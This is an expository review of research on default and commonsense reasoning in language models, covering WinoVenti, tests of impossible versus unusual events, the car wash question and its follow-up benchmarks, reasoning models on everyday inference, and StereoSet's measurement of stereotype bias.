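Negation reverses an association explicitly. In everyday life, people more often have to notice for themselves that something normally true doesn't hold.

"Dogs have four legs" is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". A three-legged dog doesn't make it false. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this tolerance of exceptions a hallmark of generics, and notes that linguists have struggled to find a systematic pattern in the exceptions that generics allow. The form of the sentence gives little indication of how many exceptions to expect. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) lists examples from ordinary text that amount to "all" (zygotes form after fertilisation), "most" (leaves grow on trees) or only "some" (crocodiles attack and eat sharks).

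Someone who understands that dogs have four legs will assume it of a dog they haven't seen, and drop the assumption if they learn that the dog lost a leg. This is called default reasoning. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, but a default conclusion may not. Apples are usually edible, for example, but a rotten one usually isn't:

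$$P(\text{edible} \mid \text{apple}) > P(\text{inedible} \mid \text{apple})$$

$$P(\text{edible} \mid \text{apple, rotten}) < P(\text{inedible} \mid \text{apple, rotten})$$

To have common sense about apples, a model needs to know both their typical properties and the exceptions. BERT and RoBERTa had learned enough typical properties to name a bear from a description, but this is not evidence that they knew the exceptions.

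### WinoVenti: the rule and its exception

Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, built a test called WinoVenti to compare the two. Its items are minimal pairs, like Winograd schemas, but Do and Pavlick deliberately chose cases where association would help with one half of the pair and hurt with the other. They built the test around BERT-large's own associations, in five steps:

1. They gave BERT-large "The apple is ___" and "The apple is not ___", and did the same for other nouns from a list of 1,854 everyday things. If a word ranked near the top in both versions, they treated it as an association that BERT had regardless of context. BERT's poor handling of negation thus became a way to find its biases.
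2. They asked crowdworkers for adjectives that would describe the thing if the association were false, such as "inedible" for an apple.
3. They kept a pair of adjectives only if BERT-large gave the usual one a higher probability than the exception in "The apple is ___".
4. Workers wrote two opening sentences that differed by one word, with each making a different adjective correct.
5. Three other workers checked each item. The researchers dropped items where both adjectives could fit or where the changed word was a synonym of the answer.

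This left 2,176 pairs. In one, Regina screamed when she picked up the pan, so the pan is hot. In the other version she shivered, so it is cold. The model has to give the correct adjective a higher probability than the other one. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| | Usual case | Exception | Effect of the changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.0 | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| BERT-large | 89.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
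| RoBERTa-large | 81.3 | 29.2 | 10.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 77.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 |
| People | 91.1 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

The last column follows from the other two. If *g* is the percentage correct on usual cases and *e* the percentage correct on exceptions, the model chose the exceptional adjective in *e*% of cases when it was right and in (100 − *g*)% when it was wrong. The difference is how much the changed word affected the choice:

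$$e - (100 - g) = g + e - 100$$

Edits such as changing "screamed" to "shivered" shifted people's choices by 81 points and BERT-large's by 8. None of the twelve models tested shifted by more than 13 points. BERT-large answered 18.4% of the exceptions correctly, so it would score at most 18.4% under paired scoring, which requires both answers in a pair to be correct.

Do and Pavlick saw the results as strong evidence that the models recalled associations regardless of context and did not "truly encode" common sense. But their selection method makes the scores on exceptions lower than they would be on a random sample. Because of step 3, BERT-large would have scored 0% on exceptions if it had ignored the opening sentences, so its 18.4% shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The opening sentence may also have shifted BERT's probabilities in the right direction without changing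 which adjective ranked first.

Some of the associations reflected a general preference for a word rather than knowledge about the thing. In 13 of BERT-large's 20 worst errors on exceptions, the model wrongly preferred "empty", a word it tended to favour for many nouns. For ALBERT-xxlarge, 41% of the associations the method found were the word "adjustable". Favouring a word across many nouns is a different failing from being unable to set aside a true fact about one of them, such as that apples are edible.

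When Do and Pavlick fine-tuned BERT-base on a mixture of usual cases and exceptions, it got only slightly better at exceptions. Fine-tuning it on exceptions alone improved its performance on new exceptions but quickly made it worse on usual cases. It seems to have learned to prefer the less typical adjective regardless of the opening sentence.

### Impossible or merely unusual?

All the models tested in WinoVenti date from 2020 or earlier. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether dozens of newer open models rate an unusual event as more probable than an impossible one. Jones and colleagues had asked a similar question about drying one's feet with a shirt or with glasses, but in their scenarios the two objects were equally unrelated to the context. Michaelov and colleagues also included cases where the impossible word was more closely related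 to the context than the unusual one.

One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five possible endings. A doctor is the typical discoverer. A patient or a guest could do it, though neither is likely to, and only "patient" is related to the subject. Medication and stamps can't discover anything, but "medication" is related to disease. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to two complete sentences at a time, using 154 sets in English. The table shows how often two of the models gave the possible event the higher probability, in percent, with chance at 50:

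| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| doctor | medication | 98.1 | 93.5 |
| patient | stamp | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| patient | medication | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| guest | stamp | 79.4 | 74.8 |
| guest | medication | 31.0 | 16.8 |

The models almost always ranked a typical event above an impossible one. In the last row, where the impossible ending is more closely related to the context, no model scored above 43% in English, and none did better than chance on a similar set in Mandarin. These later models therefore still tended to favour related words, as BERT did.

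Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The larger models generally ended up better at the other comparisons, but not at guests against medication, where the smallest finished at 29.7% and the largest at 29.0%.

The researchers measured word probabilities and didn't ask the models whether each event was possible. A model could have learned that medication can't discover anything without this showing in its predictions. People seldom write about guests discovering cures, so a good predictor of text should give that sentence a very low probability even though the event is possible. The models had no instruction training and at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. The study is good evidence that relatedness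 can outweigh possibility in a model's word probabilities, but it doesn't show that a current chat model would say a medication could discover a cure.

### Plausibility in ambiguous sentences

In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (April 2026), Karakaş tested a subtler use of everyday knowledge. One Turkish sentence describes the bodyguard of a model who ran away from reporters as very strong. The grammar allows either person to have run away, but fashion models have more reason than bodyguards to flee reporters. Both readings are possible, so a reader has to judge which is more likely.

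The study used 40 such sentences. In half, everyday knowledge favoured the first person in the English word order (here, the bodyguard), and in the other half it favoured the second. The 86 Turkish speakers answered a question about who was meant. For the language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two continuations, one for each reading. The table shows how often each chose the first person:

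| | When knowledge favoured that reading | When it favoured the other | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A small DeepSeek model adapted to Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% | −20 |

The study's subtitle, which says that humans succeed and large language models do not, is too strong for these data. Karakaş tested Qwen3-30B on only 20 of the sentences, so its shift of −20 points is the difference between choosing the first person seven times out of ten in one condition and nine out of ten in the other. None of the three models' shifts in choices was statistically reliable. The DeepSeek model's margin of error is about 31 points either way, barely wide enough to include a shift as large as people's. A finer measure, of how strongly Qwen preferred each reading, did show a significant effect in the wrong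 direction. Karakaş acknowledges that the strongest models for Turkish were not tested. The results give some reason to doubt that these three models use plausibility as people do, but they are little evidence about the best models of 2026.

### Reasoning models and everyday inference

Many recent models, known as reasoning models, have extra training in working through a problem step by step before answering, mostly on mathematics, science and programming. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested whether these models are also better at everyday inference, comparing four of them with three non-reasoning models instructed to write out their steps.

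The models had to decide whether one statement follows from another. The 200 problems covered ten patterns of inference, including some where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. For example, if you ought to recycle a bottle, standard logic allows the conclusion that you ought to recycle it or burn it at home. Most people would object to that. In the other direction, "You may have cake or fruit" would normally be taken to mean that you may have cake, but standard logic doesn't license the inference. The table shows how often the models gave the everyday answer, from the lowest-scoring model in each group to the highest:

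| Does the conclusion follow? | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in logic and in everyday judgement | 100% | 99.2–100% |
| In logic only | 2.5–22.5% | 25.0–66.7% |
| In everyday judgement only | 12.1–40.0% | 47.9–92.9% |
| In neither | 100% | 80.8–100% |

The first row includes inferences that depend on "not". For example, if rain makes the ground wet and the ground isn't wet, then it isn't raining. Both groups got all of these right, and so did the non-reasoning models when they answered without writing out any steps. On problems this simple, these models don't show BERT's tendency to ignore "not".

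In the second and third rows, the reasoning models usually followed formal logic. The fairest comparisons are within two pairs of models, where both models in a pair share a base model but had different later training. On problems where the conclusion follows only in formal logic, the reasoning version of Qwen3 gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the non-reasoning version. For OLMo 3.1, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%. Ozeki and colleagues concluded that training on formal problems had biased the reasoning models towards formal rules.

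This error is almost the opposite of the one in WinoVenti. The reasoning models applied a rule where it didn't fit, whereas BERT followed an association when the situation called for something else. On the knowledge view, applying a general rule distinguishes reasoning from association, but common sense also requires recognising when a rule doesn't suit the situation.

The models may also have interpreted "Determine whether statement B follows from statement A" as a logic exercise, for which the formal answers are correct. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to consider what people would naturally infer, the reasoning version of OLMo gave the everyday answer on 75% of the disputed problems, up from 31%, and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two OpenAI models, did so on 49%, up from 9%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the standard the models applied, though some remained even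 with the instruction. The researchers took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and language and didn't check them against the judgements of ordinary people.

Ozeki and colleagues also designed the problems not to depend on knowledge of the world, and they say they were not testing common sense in general. Their results can't show whether reasoning models still follow a strong everyday association, such as the one between short distances and walking, when it leads to the wrong answer.

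## The car wash question: a strong association against an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

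As in the earlier tests of exceptions, the usual association, here between short distances and walking, gives the wrong answer. WinoVenti included a clue in its opening sentence, such as someone screaming when they pick up a pan. This question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, so a model has to supply that requirement itself.

### The trial of 53 models

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

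| Correct answers out of ten | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

Altogether, 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were right. The usual reasons in the wrong answers were that walking such a short way is quicker, saves fuel and is better for the environment.

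Correct answers weren't always based on the requirement. In a preliminary single run, eleven models answered "drive", but two of them, both from Perplexity, gave the reason that producing food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. One of the two, Sonar, gave much the same reasoning in all ten later runs but answered "walk" each time.

Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends supplying models with extra context, a service Opper sells. The finding for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least has independent support. Jo asked that model a version of the question twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving.

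Opper also had the data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich states that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored higher than people, so the correct number is 46. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, about the same as people.

Some of the people probably made the same mistake as the models. Many may have been clicking without much thought, but guessing would account for all the wrong answers only if 57% of people had guessed. On the reasoning view, a model should err about as often as people do when the usual association leads to the wrong answer. In February 2026, about eight of the 53 models met that standard on this question, and the rest did worse.

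### Is the question oddly posed?

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes a complaint that the question is a "stupid and unclear example", and describes the challenge as a test of whether a model can work out what the user intends. Asking whether to walk or drive normally implies that both would work. Nobody with a dirty car in the driveway would need to ask, so a cooperative listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. At least one answer in Opper's trial fits that reading. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

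*The Car Wash Test*, on the blog thinkingaides, replies that unless told otherwise, a listener should assume that the person is with their car, that the car runs, and that they want it washed at the car wash they mentioned. This seems the more natural reading, although 28.5% of people chose "walk", which suggests that it isn't the only one.

One of Jo's experiments tests the objection more directly. When the prompt said that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs, up from none. So uncertainty about where the car was can explain only part of the failure.

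Another change to the prompt helped much more. When Jo told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures. When the model had recommended walking and Jo asked how the car would get washed that way, it changed its answer 95% of the time. That question almost gives the answer away, but the model evidently had the fact it needed. The knowledge view predicts this kind of failure, in which a model gives the usual answer despite having the facts to reject it. However, Jo tested only one model on one question.

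### Changing the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the trip's distance and purpose combine to produce the answer. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested Gopher on HellaSwag.) They later revised the paper substantially, giving it a new title and more cautious claims.

They used seven open models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. For a prompt *x*, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

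$$s(x) = \log P(\text{walk} \mid x) - \log P(\text{drive} \mid x)$$

A positive score means the model prefers walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking on all six phrasings of the car wash question. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving on all six.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a question about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that treats the car's presence as essential should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. These are the results for five of the models:

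| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Shortest distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash | Correlation between the two curves | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 1 km | 0.97 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2 km | 0.96 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1 km | 0.96 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km | 0.94 | −2.0 |
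| gpt-oss-120b | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | 0.92 | −2.5 |

In each model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands. Washing the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount *k*:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - k$$

For example, if the logarithms are natural, Qwen3.5-27B's scores at 10 metres correspond to odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of walking to the coffee shop and 11 to 1 in favour of walking to the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore made a considerable difference, but it was only weighed against the distance, like rain or a heavy bag, when it should have ruled out walking.

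The same thing happened with questions about getting petrol and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three errands and seven models, the correlation with the coffee shop curve was at least 0.80. But the difference between the curves was only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average.

The correct answers from gpt-oss-120b are hard to interpret. Its car wash curve had the same shape as the others but started lower, partly because the model favoured walking less in general. It barely favoured walking even for a trip to a coffee shop 10 metres away. As Li and colleagues put it, "a model that says drive has not necessarily thought about the car". But the shape of the curve doesn't show that the model failed to take the car into account. Someone who understands that the car has to be at the car wash may still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, since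 the longer trip gives two reasons to drive. A preference for walking would be clear evidence of a mistake.

The scores also measure only a model's immediate inclination, because the researchers recorded the probabilities before it could write any reasoning. That inclination can be odd. For example, gpt-oss-20b did not favour driving to the coffee shop at any distance up to 100 kilometres.

Some requirements determined most models' answers. In one variation, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the shop that could, regardless of the price difference. When the user had to get a large purchase home, four of the six chose a workable method at every distance.

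The revision also weakened the first version's claim that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. Those ratios compared the effect of changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres with the effect of changing the errand to buying a coffee. With milder changes of wording, the ratio for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 9.2 to 1.2. The researchers now treat the ratios only as a rough ranking.

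### From HOB to CORE-100

To find out whether the problem went beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts called the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. The misleading cue might be that an option is near, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right. The unstated requirement might be that an object has to be present, that a method can do the job, or that a shop is open. They ran each of fourteen models ten times on every prompt.

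The first version's headline result was that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right in all ten runs. The revision points out that this figure combines prompts that have a hidden requirement with prompts that don't. On the main set of prompts with a requirement, models got 84.2% of individual answers right on average. They did worst, at 61.5%, when the requirement was that an object be present, as in the car wash question.

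The models did worse, at 73.9%, on prompts rewritten to remove the requirement. In one, the user is going to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Errors on such prompts suggest that a model may recommend driving to a car wash whatever the user wants to do there. But the rewrites also differed from the originals by an average of ten words in length, so the lower scores could have other causes.

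CORE-100 was designed to remove that doubt. In each of its 100 minimal pairs, one small edit decides whether the requirement applies. For example, one pair changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry home on foot, to a lamp, which is light enough. The two versions of each pair offer the same two actions and differ in length by at most two words.

The researchers had 20 people rate the scenarios and two more check that only the intended fact had changed. Five of the raters judged each version of a scenario, and at least four had to prefer the intended action. This addresses the objection to the original question, because a pair counted only if people agreed on the right answer. The process ruled out scenarios about replacing a watch battery at a jeweller's and using household bleach in a pool, since people could reasonably disagree about what was possible.

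The HOB scenario about getting a car washed before a road trip also failed validation, even after a rewrite. That doesn't necessarily count against the viral question, because the raters had to agree on both versions of the scenario, and the problem may have been with the version that removed the requirement.

### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

In each pair, one option satisfies the requirement but usually takes more trouble, such as driving to fetch the couch. Call it the heavier option. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the share of answers that choose it when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the share that choose it when the edit has removed the requirement. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the difference:

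$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always answers "drive" has *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1. It gets every question with a requirement right, but its selectivity is zero. Group scoring of Winograd schemas likewise gives no credit for always choosing the same answer.

A model can make two kinds of mistake. Under-activation, 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>, is the rate at which it misses a requirement that applies. Over-activation, *p*<sub>R</sub>, is the rate at which it acts on one that doesn't. Its accuracy over both versions is:

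$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A test that contains only questions with a requirement, such as the car wash question, reports *p*<sub>A</sub> instead. The difference between the two figures is:

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_A + p_R - 1}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2} = \frac{\text{over-activation} - \text{under-activation}}{2}$$

The one-sided test therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that applies requirements needlessly more often than it misses them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the heavier option 100% of the time when it was needed and 18.4% of the time when it wasn't. Its one-sided score is 1.000, but its accuracy over both versions is 0.908. The 0.092 difference is half its over-activation rate, since it had no under-activation.

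For GPT-5.4, the two shares are 0.916 and 0.306. It missed requirements at a rate of 0.084, so the one-sided score is too high by (0.306 − 0.084)/2, or 0.111. The model's accuracy over both versions is 0.805.

All ten models that the researchers tested in July 2026 had more over-activation than under-activation, so a one-sided test would have flattered every one of them. These are the results for six models and the human raters:

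| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Accuracy over both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
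| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Paired scoring also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on questions with a requirement but fourth on selectivity. Counting each model's most common answer to each question, Opus 4.6 was right on both versions in 81 pairs and chose the heavier option both times in the other 19. GPT-5.4 was right on both versions in 63 pairs, chose the heavier option both times in 29, and chose the easier option both times in 8.

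Selectivity counts the two kinds of mistake equally, although their consequences usually differ. Someone who drives to collect a lamp wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to collect a couch can't bring it home. A user might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a requirement, to DeepSeek R1, which missed 3.6% of them. But the over-activation results give a reason to doubt that Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score came entirely from noticing when a requirement applied.

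### Comparison with people

DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity of 0.876 is slightly higher than the raters' 0.867. The human figure is biased upward because the researchers calculated it from the same ratings they used to select the pairs. If two of five raters chose the unintended action, perhaps through carelessness, the researchers rewrote or dropped the scenario, and those answers don't count. New raters would probably make some similar mistakes on the final pairs and score lower.

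The raters were also trained and paid, unlike people clicking one of two buttons, and some saw revised versions of scenarios they had already rated. With only 100 pairs, a difference of 0.009 is too small to show that the model is better than people. But DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human figure even though that figure is biased in the raters' favor. The model missed fewer requirements than the raters did and applied unnecessary ones slightly more often.

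The weaker models had the most trouble with the 16 pairs that resemble the car wash question, in which an object has to be present. When the requirement applied, the ten models chose the heavier option 73% of the time on these pairs, compared with at least 92% on each other kind of pair. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

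Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4 but too broad for the whole group. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on these questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 96%. However, all four applied requirements where there were none.

### Instructions that seem to help

Jo included no version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so the instruction to write out the task may have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at identifying the requirement or simply more likely to recommend driving.

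Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three similar instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, by 0.041. When told to list the conditions, GPT-5.4 was no better at noticing requirements and applied unnecessary ones 4.9 points more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

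On HOB, the same list of conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. That gain came from the prompts without a requirement. On prompts with a requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Automatic grading can hide over-activation or exaggerate it. When the researchers told GPT-5.4, the grader, which requirement each pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement didn't apply. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

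### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Stating the requirement in the prompt, for example by adding that the couch is too heavy to carry, brought every model to at least 95% on the questions where it applied. This shows that the models can use the fact when the prompt states it, but not that they had already learned it.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to separate the two by asking for the knowledge on its own. Their SaliTrap test has 1,145 tasks that can't be done as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. Each task includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, the model has to point out the problem and not produce a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 54.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. These scores don't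 show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that a strong model had failed.

When Wu and colleagues removed the task and its figures and asked again, the models often produced the relevant fact. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge and that the original wording had suppressed it. But in the cases they asked about, the model had already mentioned the problem and then gone ahead anyway, so it clearly had the fact. Cases in which the model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, would be more informative.

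*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) looks for the knowledge inside the model in two ways. It tests whether a simple classifier can tell from the model's internal numbers that a requirement applies. It also tests whether copying in internal numbers from a prompt that states the requirement corrects the answer without making the paired answer wrong. The second test is more convincing, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses. The paper concludes that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it when answering, and that instructions in the prompt can't fix this.

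### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) extended the idea to 100 short questions of twenty kinds. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and another is whether to google troubleshooting steps for an internet connection that is down. Of the eight Claude and GPT models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, while GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored 39.7%. Questions with an unstated physical requirement were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%.

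That average is based on five questions. Tang reports running every question ten times but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three runs, and some of the published category scores are possible only with three. Tang also describes the questions as trivially easy for people but has no formal human baseline, and the 71.5% in Opper's survey shows that this claim needs checking.

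BrainBench also lacks matching questions where the obvious answer is correct. For example, it doesn't pair the question about returning a rental car with one about returning a signed form, which the user could do on foot. A model could therefore score well by learning to reject the obvious answer to any short puzzle, without working out what each situation requires.

### Newer models and a famous question

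By the spring of 2026, more models were answering the car wash question correctly. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, collected 89 answers from consumer chat products between March and May, and 55 recommended driving. Most were single answers from each model and setting, so individual results could be flukes. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words, when step-by-step thinking was off, and all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving when it was on. DeepSeek R1 changed from "walk" in April to "drive" in May.

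In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, a recorded session from about July 2026, four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5) gave one answer each. All four chose "drive" and explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

By then the question was famous and may have been in models' training data. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", which may mean that it had trained on the question or only that it detected the trick. A model that can search the web can find the answer without having trained on it. In another Opper session, *I want to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited published accounts of the "car wash test". Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted by IBM, says the original question no longer works as a challenge because "it's been learned".

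Memorising the Mastodon post can hardly explain Claude Opus 4.6's ten correct answers in Opper's February trial. The trial appeared four days after the post, too soon for models already on sale to have been trained on it. A later correct answer is weaker evidence, especially from a model that fails on similar questions. For example, GPT-5.4 chose "drive" in the session with Sonar Pro, but in CORE-100 it missed more than half of the requirements that an object be present.

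Changing the details of a familiar question can help expose memorisation. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that accuracy on a simple arithmetic puzzle varied widely across versions with the same structure and difficulty. Reasoning models did better than others, but their accuracy still varied a great deal. For the car wash question, changing the errand is more useful than changing the distance. A model that has memorised "drive" will still be right if the distance is changed to 80 metres, but it will also wrongly answer "drive" if the errand is to pick up a gift card.

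## Associations about social groups: when a shared assumption is a stereotype

Researchers credit a model for preferring what is typical when it names a bear from its fur and claws, but they may count the same kind of preference as a fault when it concerns a group of people. A social stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, and models learn such beliefs from text just as they learn facts about bears. Some commonsense tests reward these beliefs. For example, to solve Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, a model has to assume that demonstrators are more likely than councilmen to advocate violence.

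### StereoSet

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) is a test of almost 17,000 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a context and three completions, of which one fits a stereotype, one goes against it, and one is unrelated. For the context "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the completions are "soft", "determined" and "fish". In half of the items, the completions are whole sentences. In one of these, the context introduces an Arab man, and the completions call him a probable terrorist, call him a pacifist, or mention a dog that wants a walk.

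Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items. Five other workers then classified each completion, and the researchers kept an item only if at least three of the five agreed. The researchers had also tried asking for neutral completions, but stopped because the workers classifying them often saw them as stereotypes or their opposites.

Suppose a model gives "soft" a probability of 0.03, "determined" 0.01 and "fish" 0.00001 (invented numbers). Both sensible words beat "fish", which raises the model's language-modelling score, *L*, the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a sensible completion to the unrelated one. "Soft" also beats "determined", which raises its stereotype score, *S*, the percentage of items in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. An ideal model would score 100 on *L* and 50 on *S*. The combined score is:

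$$\text{Combined} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

BERT-base has an *L* of 85.4 and an *S* of 58.3, so its combined score is 85.4 × 41.7/50, or 71.2. These are some of the other results:

| Model | Language-modelling score | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the most negative option | 65.1 | 60.8 | 51.1 |
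| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 59.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

Nadeem and colleagues concluded that the models had strong stereotypical biases. That seems overstated for the averages, since GPT-2 large scored the anti-stereotype higher than the stereotype in about 40% of items. But the bias was much greater for some groups. A combination of three models scored the stereotype higher in 78% of the items about mothers and 75% of those about Africans.

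Models with better language-modelling scores also tended to have higher stereotype scores, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Nadeem and colleagues thought this might be unavoidable for models trained on real text. Part of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated, because a model that can hardly tell sensible completions from nonsense will choose between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions almost at random, which gives it a stereotype score near 50.

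The ranking also depends on the scoring method. RoBERTa-base looks nearly neutral in the table, but its stereotype score rose to 58.5, slightly above BERT-large's 58.0, when the researchers instead scored how well each model could predict the context from the completion. A score of 50 doesn't show that a model has no preferences, since strong preferences for the stereotype in half the items and against it in the other half would give the same score.

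### Truth, harm and the individual

One possible reason to treat associations about bears and people differently is that bears do have fur, while many stereotypes are false. This reason applies to the item about the Arab man, since hardly any Arabs are terrorists, but not to all of StereoSet. Its associations with mothers include caring and cooking, which are probably true of most mothers. And "lawyers are dishonest" is a generic, like "dogs have four legs", so one honest lawyer doesn't refute it.

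Nadeem and colleagues base their argument on harm, citing research showing that overgeneralised beliefs hurt the groups they describe, even when the beliefs are flattering, such as that Asians are good at maths. This is why their ideal model prefers neither the stereotype nor the anti-stereotype. A person may lose a job because of what a model assumes about their group, whereas assuming that bears like fish does bears no harm. But the harm depends on what someone uses the model for. A model that helps moderators find racist posts needs to have learned which associations are stereotypes.

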